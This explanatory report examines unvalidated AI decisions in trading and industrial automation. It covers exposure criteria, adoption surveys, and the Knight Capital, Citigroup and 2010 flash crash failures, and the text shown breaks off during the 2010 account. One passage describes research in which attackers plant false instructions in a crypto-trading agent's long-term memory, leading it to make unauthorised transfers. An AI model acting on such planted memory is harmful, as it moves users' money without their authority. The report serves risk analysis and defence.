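# Unvalidated AI Decisions in Finance and Industrial Automation: Exposure, Failure Modes and Safety Assurance

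## How an AI output becomes a trade or a machine movement

An unvalidated AI decision is an output of a learned model that changes a trade, a payment, a machine movement or a process setting when there is no evidence that the model's errors stay within a stated limit. A learned model is a program whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in ordinary software. Banks and trading firms use such models to forecast prices and place orders. Warehouses and factories use them to choose where a robot arm should grip. Process plants, which make or treat things like fuel, chemicals and drinking water, use them to monitor equipment and sometimes to adjust it.

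In all of these places, the model is one part of a chain. Other software turns its output into an order or a movement, and further equipment may stop either one before it does damage. The harm a wrong output can cause depends at least as much on the rest of the chain as on the model.

### From market data to an order

In algorithmic trading, a computer sets the timing, price or size of orders. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, counts a trade as algorithmic even when a human trader approves each order before it goes out, because the computer has already fixed what the order contains (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026).

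*AI in Trading* (2026), a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body for wholesale markets, follows one such system from end to end. The system belongs to an imaginary dealer that quotes clients the prices at which it will buy and sell currencies. The system first collects market prices, the dealer's own positions, and text such as news and central bank reports. A large language model (a model that processes and produces text) then turns the text into a numerical signal, such as a score for how optimistic the news is. Language models are slow by currency trading standards, so the dealer keeps this one several steps away from the market.

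A second layer of models works on the signals. One predicts prices or client interest, another compares the dealer's positions with the risk it is willing to carry, and a third estimates the cost of a trade, including the trade's own effect on the price. At this stage the system has produced only numbers. All three models update on live data, so the versions in use may differ slightly from those the dealer tested.

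Order logic turns the numbers into actions. If the models forecast a rising euro, the pricing algorithm can raise the prices at which the dealer offers to buy and sell euros, which makes the dealer more likely to buy and less likely to sell. The execution algorithm can also send a buy order to a trading venue. The dealer tunes this stage by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error using rewards. Pre-trade controls then automatically check each order's price, size and other properties, and block any order that fails a check. An order that passes goes to the exchange or another venue, and the dealer owns the position once a counterparty's order matches it.

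The learned part of this chain can be large or small. FMSB gives the example of an algorithm that spreads a big order over the day to get roughly the market's average price. Learned models forecast the day's prices and volumes, and fixed rules do all the splitting and scheduling. FMSB's example at the other end of the range is a trading program that chooses its own quotes and order sizes and keeps learning from the results.

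### From a sensor reading to a movement

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable manipulator with three or more programmable axes. A robot cell comprises the robot, its task, the surrounding equipment and the safeguarded space that keeps people at a distance. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, counts the arm, its controller and a hand-held teaching device among the basic components. For most of the field's history, a technician used that device to record a path and the arm repeated it. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) places such fixed programs on the lowest of five levels. The higher levels are, in ascending order, programs that adjust to sensor readings, models that learn one task on one machine, broadly trained models that need a little tuning for each new task, and general models that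 need only an instruction or a demonstration.

Amazon's Robin robots, which lift packages one at a time from jumbled piles, belong on the middle rung. Perception software uses sensor data to locate the packages, and a learned model estimates the chance that each of many possible grips will succeed. According to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023), Amazon trained this model on more than 394,000 picks from real production. The software ranks the grips and checks the most promising ones for collisions before the arm moves.

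The last step is motion control, which usually involves no machine learning. *Planning Method for Skill-Based Control of Robots Using a PLC* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that runs factory equipment, sends a position, a speed and an acceleration to the robot's own controller. The robot controller carries out the motion and reports back.

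Newer systems combine several of these steps in one model. A vision-language-action model is a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the model takes in the latest images and outputs a batch of 10 to 50 future actions, and the robot performs them in order before the cycle repeats. One well-known model, π0, runs once every 500 milliseconds and needs up to 100 milliseconds to compute. Between runs the arm follows commands based on old images, so a hand that enters the scene just after the camera captures an image may not affect the model's commands for half a second or more.

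In *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), a system for robots in 3D printing, each action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation, and one to open or close it. A remote server computes these actions in batches. A workstation beside the robot then smooths the numbers, clips them to an allowed range and checks the commands before the robot executes them. A separate model may also do the planning. *ROSA* (2026), a design for supplying a whole factory's robots with models, includes a planner that breaks the task of packing an assembly kit into short instructions, such as picking up the screws and placing them in the tray, and sends each one to the action model.

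A second path runs in parallel and takes no input from the AI. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into detection, evaluation and reaction. Detection occurs when someone walks through a light curtain, which is a row of beams across an opening, or presses an emergency stop. A safety controller evaluates the signal, and two heavy switches called contactors then cut the power to the motors. The arm stops even if the picking model is commanding it to move at full speed towards the person.

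A process plant has a similar division. Its basic unit is the control loop, in which a sensor measures a temperature or pressure, and a local controller compares the reading with a target and moves a valve to close the gap. Operators watch many loops at once and change the targets, while a separate shutdown system halts the process if a reading passes a danger level. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners from six other countries, describes uses for learned models at several levels. Some local controllers run small models that detect anomalies or balance loads, and models at higher levels warn of failing equipment or recommend actions to the operator. Language models are mostly used on the business side, with data exported from the plant. CISA urges caution with any AI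 that acts directly on control and says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

### AI decisions, validation and independent limits

An AI decision is an output of a learned model that sets or directly changes a trade, a payment, a machine movement or a process setting. An output that a person weighs before acting, such as a price forecast on a trader's screen or a maintenance warning sent to an engineer, is advice, not an AI decision. The volume forecast in FMSB's order-splitting example is an AI decision because the orders change whenever the forecast changes, even though the forecast passes through fixed rules before it affects the market.

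Validation means showing that a model's errors stay within a stated limit, using tests that represent the conditions of use. For a picking robot, the claim might be that fewer than one grip in a hundred fails on the mix of packages the site handles. This definition is stricter than some industry usage. FMSB asks that validation establish, at a minimum, that a model gives the same output under equivalent conditions, but a model that produces the same wrong price every time would pass that test. FMSB also wants firms to keep comparing forecasts with what later happened. In live use, this monitoring measures error only after the orders have gone out.

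An unvalidated decision is an AI decision that a firm acts on without this evidence, or outside the conditions the evidence covers. The decision may still be correct. Even if a firm is careful at the start, the evidence can gradually stop applying to its model. ESMA warns that small recalibrations of a trading algorithm can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. CISA points out that a change to a plant's production process can make a model less accurate even though the model itself stays the same.

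An independent limit is a control outside the AI model that blocks or stops an action whatever the model outputs. Examples are the dealer's cap on order size, the light curtain with its contactors, and the plant's shutdown system. These controls are attractive because they are simple enough for their failure rates to be calculated. In a Siemens emergency-stop design that Ding and colleagues use as a reference, the evaluation stage has a calculated rate of dangerous failure of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one in 200 million hours. FMSB bases its case for AI in trading on the same idea. It argues that as models become harder to explain, firms should put less effort into interpreting them and more into monitoring outputs and limiting what an output can do.

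That argument holds only for the quantity the limit measures. With a cap of 1,000 shares per order, an algorithm stuck in a loop can still buy 1,000 shares again and again, which is why ESMA expects firms to check the running total as well. Similarly, if each of a robot's steps is limited to one centimetre, fifty steps can still move the gripper half a metre.

The limit must also be independent in practice. Ding and colleagues built a conventional safety chain around a walking humanoid robot and found that the limit was only partly independent. Cutting the power makes the robot fall, so to stop safely it must stand still and keep its balance, which requires its own balancing software to keep working. They could use established methods to account for the external chain up to the point where the stop command left the safety controller, but they had no failure rate for the robot's response.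 Any robot with a learned controller has a milder version of this problem. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) concludes that vision-language-action models cannot run in industry as unconstrained controllers, because a model that misreads an instruction or reports an object that is not there could drive an arm into a worker's space.

### Two senses of spread

Unvalidated AI can spread when firms hand more decisions to it. For example, a dealer might extend a currency model to bonds, or a warehouse operator might install a picking model at ten more sites. A single error can also spread to other firms, machines or markets. Wider adoption gives each error more places to reach, but the two kinds of spread need different remedies, and an error can travel far through a market even after adoption has stopped.

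In trading, one program often affects another through the price itself. FMSB imagines two corporate bond dealers, each with its own reinforcement learning program that sets quotes and order sizes. An event leads the first program to withdraw its offers to buy. The price drops, so the second program withdraws too, and the price drops further. A program may also treat a price drop caused by its own selling as new information and sell faster. This can happen even if the dealers share no software, though similar designs make it more likely. The general term is herding, in which many traders take the same side at the same time and so amplify a price move.

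Robots seldom pass errors to each other in this way. More often, several fail at once because they share a component, model, data source or supplier, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Robin fleet handled up to 6 million packages a day and had moved more than 2 billion in all. If an update led the fleet's picking model to overestimate the arms' grip on one kind of packaging, every arm that received the update would begin to drop those packages, including arms in buildings hundreds of miles apart. A central server like the one in *ROSA* could also cause a common-cause failure, since all the robots that depend on it could lose their models at the same time.

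### Five criteria of exposure

An activity's exposure to unvalidated decisions depends on five properties: how much the AI decides without a rule or a person, how long a person has to intervene, whether anyone can undo the action, how strongly the firms or machines are coupled, and whether an independent limit bounds the worst output. Autonomy and coupling are also central to the market model in Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026). Gong argues that the danger to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how firms connect and govern them. The market model is theoretical, and Gong says that the paper's data exercise does not validate it. It gives a reason to examine these properties but does not measure how much each one matters.

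How much an AI decides depends little on how advanced it is. A simple model that sets the size of every order has more discretion than a deep network that supplies one input to a fixed formula. FMSB likewise traces risk to the scope and complexity of the task. A human approver reduces the AI's discretion only if the approver can judge the output. CISA warns that operators who rely on AI may miss whatever the AI misses and may lose the skill to run the equipment without it.

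The time available to intervene varies widely. In a hypothetical case from CISA, a model predicts a generator failure 30 days ahead, so an engineer who doubts the prediction has weeks to open the casing and look. A person standing beside a robot controlled by π0 has half a second between batches of movements.

Whether an action can be reversed also depends partly on timing. A trader can cancel an order until it is filled. After that, the trader can only offset it with an opposite trade at the current market price, which does not recover any loss. A robot can pick up a box it dropped but cannot undo an injury such as a crushed hand, and resetting a temperature does not recover a batch that has already spoiled.

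Errors spread through two kinds of coupling, prices and shared components. Coupling also determines whether a fallback exists. CISA recommends that a plant be able to return to conventional automation or manual control when its AI fails, but this helps only if the fallback does not rely on the same data, network or supplier as the AI.

The last criterion is how much damage can occur within the limit, because there is no assurance that an unvalidated model's worst output will be rare. Coupling matters again here because each limit covers only one dealer or robot. Ten dealers can all stay within their order caps while selling the same bond in the same minute. Similarly, a safety controller protects the people around one robot, but if a faulty update makes every robot in a warehouse trip its safety stop, the whole warehouse comes to a standstill even though nobody is hurt.

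## Surveys of where AI already makes decisions

In finance, a learned model can make AI decisions when it splits or routes large orders, quotes prices to clients, runs a trading bot for a retail or crypto investor, makes payments for a customer, or approves a loan. In industry, the main candidates are robot arms in factories, picking robots in warehouses, driverless trucks in mines, and models that adjust a process plant's settings. Surveys and official reviews show roughly how common some of these uses are, but most count either the firms that use AI or the machines in service. Neither number shows how often a model acts without a person weighing its output first.

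### Learned models inside trading systems

FMSB's review sorts the uses of AI in trading into support tools, input modules and system logic. Support tools help with work around a trade, such as drafting research or turning a client's chat message into a trade ticket, and typically have no contact with the market. Input modules supply estimates, such as forecasts of price and volume, to a larger trading system. FMSB heard about this use most often. In system logic, a model makes part of the trading decision itself. For example, a router might choose which exchange receives an order, or a bot might carry out a sequence of trades on someone's behalf. In many cases, firms were already using models to route and split orders at scale before the recent advances in AI.

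FMSB also reports that no market-facing AI runs with full autonomy. Each model sits inside a wider system with controls that do not rely on AI, and human traders supervise the system and can intervene. Supervision here means watching the system and being able to stop it, not approving each order. FMSB notes that choosing between venues may be simple, but a router can do it at great speed and scale. An input module can also make AI decisions, as the volume forecast in FMSB's order-splitting example does. A firm could therefore make thousands of AI decisions a day without having any AI that is fully autonomous by FMSB's standard.

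FMSB based its review on discussions with practitioners at its member firms rather than on a sample, so it can describe uses but cannot estimate what share of trading they account for, and firms outside the membership may behave differently. FMSB leaves out ordinary regressions and simple decision trees because firms already have established procedures for governing them. It gives little attention to generative AI (models that produce text or other content) because it understands that firms do not use such models directly in trading. The review covers techniques from gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, to deep networks and reinforcement learning.

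The Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, reached a similar conclusion two months later. *AI in Capital Markets* (2026), an exploratory study rather than a survey, judges that fully autonomous trading by AI agents "is not widespread". It also cites a 2023 AFM study, which found that machine learning had become widespread in algorithmic trading. The two findings are compatible because many trading algorithms contain a learned model, but few firms let an AI program run a strategy from research to execution.

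News reports often don't make this distinction. 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese article based on Financial Times reporting, states that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not allow AI to decide trades on its own. That statement is easier to reconcile with the AFM's finding about algorithmic trading if "AI" refers to the newer programs built on language models rather than to every learned model.

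### What firms mean by an agent

Recent surveys of financial firms concentrate on these newer programs, called agents. In a large language model agent, a language model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in UK finance, published their latest AI survey in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, and 105 completed the full survey, which included detailed questions on agents. Of those 105, 80% had agents that support human decisions, 46% had agents that act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and complete actions with limited human involvement in real time. The groups overlap because one firm can run several agents.

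At most 9% of the 105 firms expected to use agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even when DIGIT included plans for the following year. Office productivity and coding were much more common uses. The 9% does not cover banks' pricing algorithms that contain an ordinary learned forecast, because these are not agents. The 46% is also hard to interpret. An agent that acts within predefined rules may need nobody's approval, but whether it makes AI decisions depends on what the rules let it do, which may be filing documents rather than moving money.

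The survey's evidence on validation is indirect. Of the 105 firms, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and around half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contracts for such systems. Only 24% said they understood third-party systems in depth, according to 凤凰网. A supplier's assurance validates a model only if the supplier has tested it under the buyer's conditions of use.

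As Legal 500 stresses, these percentages describe the participating firms rather than the whole UK sector. They also give a small lender the same weight as a global bank. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that the ten largest respondents accounted for 43% of all AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. The 2% would therefore understate the importance of the two firms with broadly autonomous agents if they were among those ten, and overstate it if they were small start-ups.

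The previous UK survey measured something closer to AI decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covered 118 firms and asked about all kinds of AI. The Stack reported that 55% of the firms' AI use cases involved some automated decision-making, and about one in 50 was fully autonomous. That figure matches the 2% from 2026 only by coincidence and doesn't show that autonomy has stood still, because the earlier number is a share of use cases and the later one is the share of firms that had a particular type of agent.

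The largest recent survey, the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), gives a much higher figure for agents. It collected responses from 628 organisations between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 352 were financial firms and the rest were regulators and AI vendors. Among the financial firms, 52% were adopting agentic AI, which is the source of the frequent claim that half of the industry uses it. That figure includes the 29% of firms that were only running pilots and the 23% that had reached a more mature stage. Cambridge Judge Business School, which houses the centre, more cautiously describes the 52% as "experimenting" in its summary, *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026).

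Most of the AI in the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey also has little to do with trades or payments. Four of the five most common uses were back-office functions, including process automation at 79% of firms and software engineering at 75%, and the fifth was customer support. Participation was voluntary, and the organisers recruited partly through LinkedIn and partner networks. The centre says its sample has a relatively high share of smaller institutions and that firms more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond.

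Definitions can change survey results even more than samples do. According to CIO Dive, a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy. Together, these figures imply that 58% of financial firms have autonomous agents, compared with 2% in the UK survey. Both figures could be right if the Alliance counts agents that act within predefined rules as autonomous.

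In a survey by Hong Kong's securities regulator, the term "agentic AI" covers a wide range of tasks. HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that the regulator surveyed 20 large financial groups, with 78 licensed affiliates, in July and August 2026. The regulator found that 30% used agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, mainly to retrieve data, draft content, develop software and run operational workflows. The list also includes "some trading-related activities", which could mean anything from preparing a report on trades to placing them.

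Surveys differ in what they count as using AI. The latest UK survey found that 86% of firms use AI, while The Paypers' *SaaScada finds UK banks unprepared for agentic AI* gives a figure of 31% for AI in core operational or decision-making processes. The 31% figure comes from a March 2026 survey of 150 innovation leaders at UK banks. SaaScada sells core banking software, so it has a commercial interest in finding that banks need to modernise.

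All of these figures are self-reported. Some firms may exaggerate their use of AI to appear modern, and others may play down an agent's autonomy when their regulator is asking. The surveys provide no way to measure either bias.

### Warnings that supervision may not last

Officials agree with FMSB that autonomous trading is rare, but some expect that to change sooner than FMSB does. FMSB expects trading systems to run without human supervision only in the longer term. In *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks such as research, "but that could change quickly". The speech cites FMSB's review as its evidence for current practice, so it does not independently confirm FMSB's finding.

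Breeden's warning is based on the speed of technical progress. The length of software task that the latest models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months in 2019 and about every four months by 2024. This is evidence of what models can do, and trading firms may adopt them more slowly. In the UK survey, firms' plans for the next year imply only modest growth in agents that trade or make payments.

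Those plans depend partly on choices that firms are free to reverse. According to HK01, Hong Kong's regulator wants controls to match an AI application's authority and potential impact but does not require a person to approve every output or action. Breeden also considers it unrealistic to rely on a person to check everything an agent does. If competitors began to profit from removing the human approver, a firm might soon abandon its own policy of keeping one.

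In November 2026, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions to be limited (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). It wanted safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority. It also warned that autonomous systems could speed up movements of deposits and investments, leaving firms and regulators less time to respond, even if each system worked as its owner intended.

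### Retail bots, payment agents and automated loans

The AFM notes that AI agents must go through brokers and trading venues' access controls to reach regulated markets. Brokers and venues can limit what reaches an exchange, but they have less influence over how a customer decides what to order. For example, the EU rules on personalised investment advice do not cover a retail investor who asks a general-purpose chatbot what to buy.

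This use is already common in the UK. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) gives an FCA figure that 80% of relatively inexperienced investors aged 18 to 40 have turned to AI for help. Only 40% of consumers recognise that they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice. The AI is giving advice if the investor weighs its suggestion before placing the order, but it is making the decision if a bot trades on that suggestion automatically. The 80% figure does not distinguish between the two. Surveys of regulated firms leave out people who run their own bots, but consumer surveys can reach them. The FCA surveyed 5,026 consumers in April 2026 about their use and views of AI in financial services.

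Crypto markets can offer even less protection, because an agent that controls a digital wallet can transfer tokens without a broker, and the transfers usually cannot be reversed once the network confirms them. The AFM describes academic research on autonomous crypto-trading agents that store messages and past logs as long-term memory. An attacker can plant a false instruction in that memory, where it persists from one task to the next and can later cause the agent to make unauthorised transfers. An agent that performed well in ordinary market conditions would still be unvalidated against such an attack unless its tests had included one.

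In payments, Breeden found that consumers and merchants had mainly used agents for recommendations while people still executed the transactions, but that technology and payment companies were working to automate that final step. The Paypers reports that by October 2026 the FCA was saying agents could already manage payments and investments. The FCA's testing programme for new products also included several pilots of payments by agents.

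Banks can refuse to let a customer's agent into an account, and some institutions have restricted such access, according to Business Quarter. The Financial Policy Committee considers it unresolved who is liable and who should compensate the customer when an agent's transaction goes wrong. In a joint statement in October, the FCA and three other UK regulators said that existing law applies to personal agents and that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation deploying it. Despite this general duty, a customer who told an agent to "refill the fridge" and received the wrong order may still have to argue over what they had authorised.

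Automated lending is older and probably more widespread than trading or paying by agent. In the Cambridge survey, 54% of financial firms were at least piloting AI for credit risk modelling, which estimates the chance that a borrower will fail to repay. The model's score counts as an AI decision if it alone is enough to approve a loan and release the money, but as advice if a loan officer reviews it first. The 54% includes both uses, as well as pilots that affect no borrowers.

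Lenders also have unusual difficulty checking these models. A lender may take months or years to discover that a loan is bad, and meanwhile the model keeps approving similar ones. The lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can check results only for people whom the model, or an earlier one, approved.

### Robots, mine trucks and process plants

The basic figures for factories are more reliable because they are counts of machines, not opinions about AI. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that a record 5 million industrial robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Factories installed more than 600,000 new ones, an increase of 11%. China accounted for 59% of new installations, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 5 mil. de roboți industriali activi în fabrici, la nivel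 global*, a Romanian summary of the federation's annual report. The summary gives forecasts of 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, and lists advances in AI, machine vision and sensors among the reasons that robots can do more kinds of work.

These totals include both robots that repeat a recorded path and robots that move according to a learned model. The age of the fleet suggests that most still use fixed programs or simple sensor-based adjustments. Robots installed in 2025 make up only about 12% of the total stock, and learned controllers were rarer in earlier years. Some owners have added learned vision or grasping software to older arms, so the share of robots making AI decisions could exceed 12%, but 5 million is clearly a poor estimate of their number.

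Humanoid robots, which often rely on learned controllers, are still rare. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, a Bulgarian article drawing on Euronews, reports that buyers took about 7,000 for industrial and professional use in 2025. That is a little over 1% of the number of industrial robots installed that year. Buyers wanted some of the humanoids only to collect data for training AI models, and carmakers that test them usually have fewer than ten. Bank of America forecasts around 90,000 deliveries in 2026.

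Some warehouses use learned control much more than the humanoid figures suggest. Amazon's Robin arms, whose learned model ranks possible grips, handle millions of packages a day. If the model influences at least one grip per package, this fleet alone makes millions of AI decisions daily. A count of robots would not show that scale or distinguish picking arms from the wheeled robots that carry shelves, many of which follow routes assigned by conventional software. The federation reports such mobile robots separately, as service robots.

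The count of industrial robots excludes driverless mine trucks and process control loops because it covers only manipulators with three or more axes. Counting the trucks would not show how many use AI to make decisions. A truck that follows a surveyed route and stops for any obstacle may need no learned model to drive. But if a truck uses a learned model to tell a rock from a cloud of dust, the model's output determines whether a vehicle weighing several hundred tonnes keeps moving.

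The same uncertainty applies to process plants. CISA's guidance covers both models that balance loads on a local controller and models that only warn of failing equipment. A plant with either kind could truthfully report that it uses AI.

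## Case reports of automated trading failures

The best public evidence of what happens when automated decisions go wrong comes from regulators' investigations, which use order records and internal messages to reconstruct individual failures. Surveys can show how many firms use automated decisions, but not the effects of a failure. Investigators have described three failures in enough detail to trace how an error reached the market: the crash of US share prices on 6 May 2010, Knight Capital's runaway orders of 1 August 2012, and a mistyped Citigroup order of 2 May 2022.

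No learned model caused any of these failures. Knight installed new software incorrectly, and a Citigroup trader typed a number into the wrong box. The main suspected cause of the 2010 flash crash is a selling program that followed a fixed rule. The cases are still relevant to AI because orders from a learned model pass through the same kinds of routers and limits, and people rely on the same kinds of alerts to notice mistakes.

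### Knight Capital and the server that missed an update

Knight was a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), traces Knight's trading failure to its order router. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was full. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg with no way to stop sending child orders, and did not retest the function. An order carrying the right yes/no marker could still activate Power Peg.

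In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's marker. Knight began installing it in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the marker activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders had been filled, but that information never reached the router. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares.

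That is roughly 1,500 trades a second, averaging about 100 shares each. A cap on the size of single orders would not have stopped such small trades. Knight needed to continuously compare the orders entering the router with those leaving it, one of the controls the SEC found missing. Knight's limit on order prices did not apply to orders received before the market opened for the opening auction, which included the 212 orders.

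Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks that it had not meant to buy. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, so it owed shares it did not have. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, an average of about $10.2 million for each minute of trading, though the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight got out of them.

Staff had an early chance to prevent the loss. Between 8:01 that morning and the start of trading at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. At the open, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the limit was not connected to anything that could stop orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it or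 sound an alarm. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the buildup was coming from.

They suspected the new code and made things worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too. A firm that returns a learned model to an earlier version could make the same mistake if the data or software around the model has changed since that version last ran. The earlier version's test results would no longer apply, so the firm would be replacing one unvalidated model with another, probably in a hurry.

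The error also affected other traders by moving prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading during the 45 minutes and the price moved by more than 10%. Some counterparties received worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others received better ones. But the disturbance came from one firm, and there is no sign in the SEC's account that other firms' programs kept it going after Knight stopped.

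The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under a rule that already required brokers to have automatic limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls against that rule and judged them adequate. They had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

### Citigroup and the order that was 7,600 times too large

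Knight had almost no controls between its router and the exchanges, but Citigroup's London trading business had many, and they stopped most of a much larger error. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms, traces the erroneous order almost minute by minute in its *Final Notice* (2024).

On the morning of a UK public holiday, a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order screen accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader entered 58 million in the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

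The trader checked the size before sending the order, but the field they looked at depended on a price feed that was not working. The software used −1 in place of the missing price, so the field showed minus 58 million. The trader had expected to see 58 million and clicked "Execute". Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A window then appeared with 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The warnings comprised 65 hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and 646 soft blocks, which the trader could dismiss without reading. One soft block applied to any basket worth more than $100 million, but its message was at the bottom of the list and read only, "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found" ("Wave notional" is the basket's total value). Missing market data had disabled both the trader's own check and the limit that should have backed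 it up, a small common-cause failure that testing any single component would not have revealed. Citigroup tested its systems one by one and did not test how an order flowed through all of them.

The hard blocks worked, but they applied only to individual stocks, with a limit of $2 billion each, and not to the basket as a whole. Each of the 65 blocks appears to have removed one stock, since the basket held 349 stocks and 284 orders reached the trading algorithm. Those orders averaged about $690 million, well below the limit. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard limit on the whole basket for about nine years, and the same limit in London would have stopped all the orders.

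The FCA, which fined Citigroup separately, gives slightly different figures for the amount that the blocks stopped.

| Stage of the order | Prudential Regulation Authority | FCA |
|---|---|---|
| Intended sale | $58 million | $58 million |
| Basket entered | $444 billion | $444 billion |
| Stopped before the algorithm | $248 billion (by subtraction) | $255 billion |
| Sent to the algorithm | $196 billion | $189 billion |
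| Suspended inside the algorithm | $163 billion | not given |
| Sold on exchanges | $1.4 billion | $1.4 billion |

Four further controls inside the algorithm suspended 242 of the 284 orders. One of them, which suspended trading in a stock once its price had moved 15% since the order arrived, caught only eight orders. Citigroup had raised the price threshold from 5% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and had not reviewed it since.

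About $33 billion of orders remained active. Citigroup sold little of that amount, largely because the algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day and the trader cancelled the orders after about 14 minutes. The trader found the mistake by chance while checking a colleague's work on a screen. The screen should have shown a gain in exposure of about $1 billion, but it showed a negative position of $800 million that was growing quickly.

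The staff responsible for watching for such errors missed this one. Those who normally monitored the algorithm were on leave, and the colleague covering for them did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. Staff on that colleague's desk were meanwhile searching the newswires for the reason European shares were falling. A second monitoring team used software that filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team sent an email about the remaining eight 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order.

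Citigroup sold only 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but that was still about 24 times what the trader intended to sell. Several European indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and two regulators fined the firm a total of about £61.6 million.

The case is more worrying for AI than the 99.7% suggests. Limits easily catch an error this large, but if a learned model had set the order at $90 million instead of $58 million, the order would not have reached even the $100 million soft block. Soft blocks also depend on a person reading the warning and thinking about it. If a program sends the orders, someone has to decide in advance whether it treats every soft block as a refusal or ignores them all, so many of the 646 warnings would either act as hard blocks or have no effect.

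### The crash of 6 May 2010

Other firms' trading mostly absorbed Knight's and Citigroup's mistakes, but in 2010 other firms' programs appear to have amplified the initial disturbance. The Dow Jones index of large US companies fell by about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and recovered nearly all of the loss within the next fifteen, with no economic news to explain either movement.

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account of the crash, written by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US derivatives and securities regulators. It attributes the crash to an already nervous market combined with one large sale of E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts to protect against a fall in its other investments. The program targeted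 sales equal to 9% of the market's trading volume.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the findings, reports that sales by the fund, high-frequency traders and others pushed the futures down by about 3% between 2:41 and 2:44. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell very quickly and hold positions only briefly. Arbitrageurs, firms that profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheaper futures and sold the corresponding shares. Their trades spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the stock market, where a fund that tracks the S&P 500 also dropped by 3%.

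By 2:45, few buyers were left who wanted to hold the contracts. In about 15 seconds, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 of them, or 49% of the total volume, largely with one another. They increased their own holdings by only about 200 contracts, so this heavy trading added hardly any new demand. The futures fell by another 1.7%.

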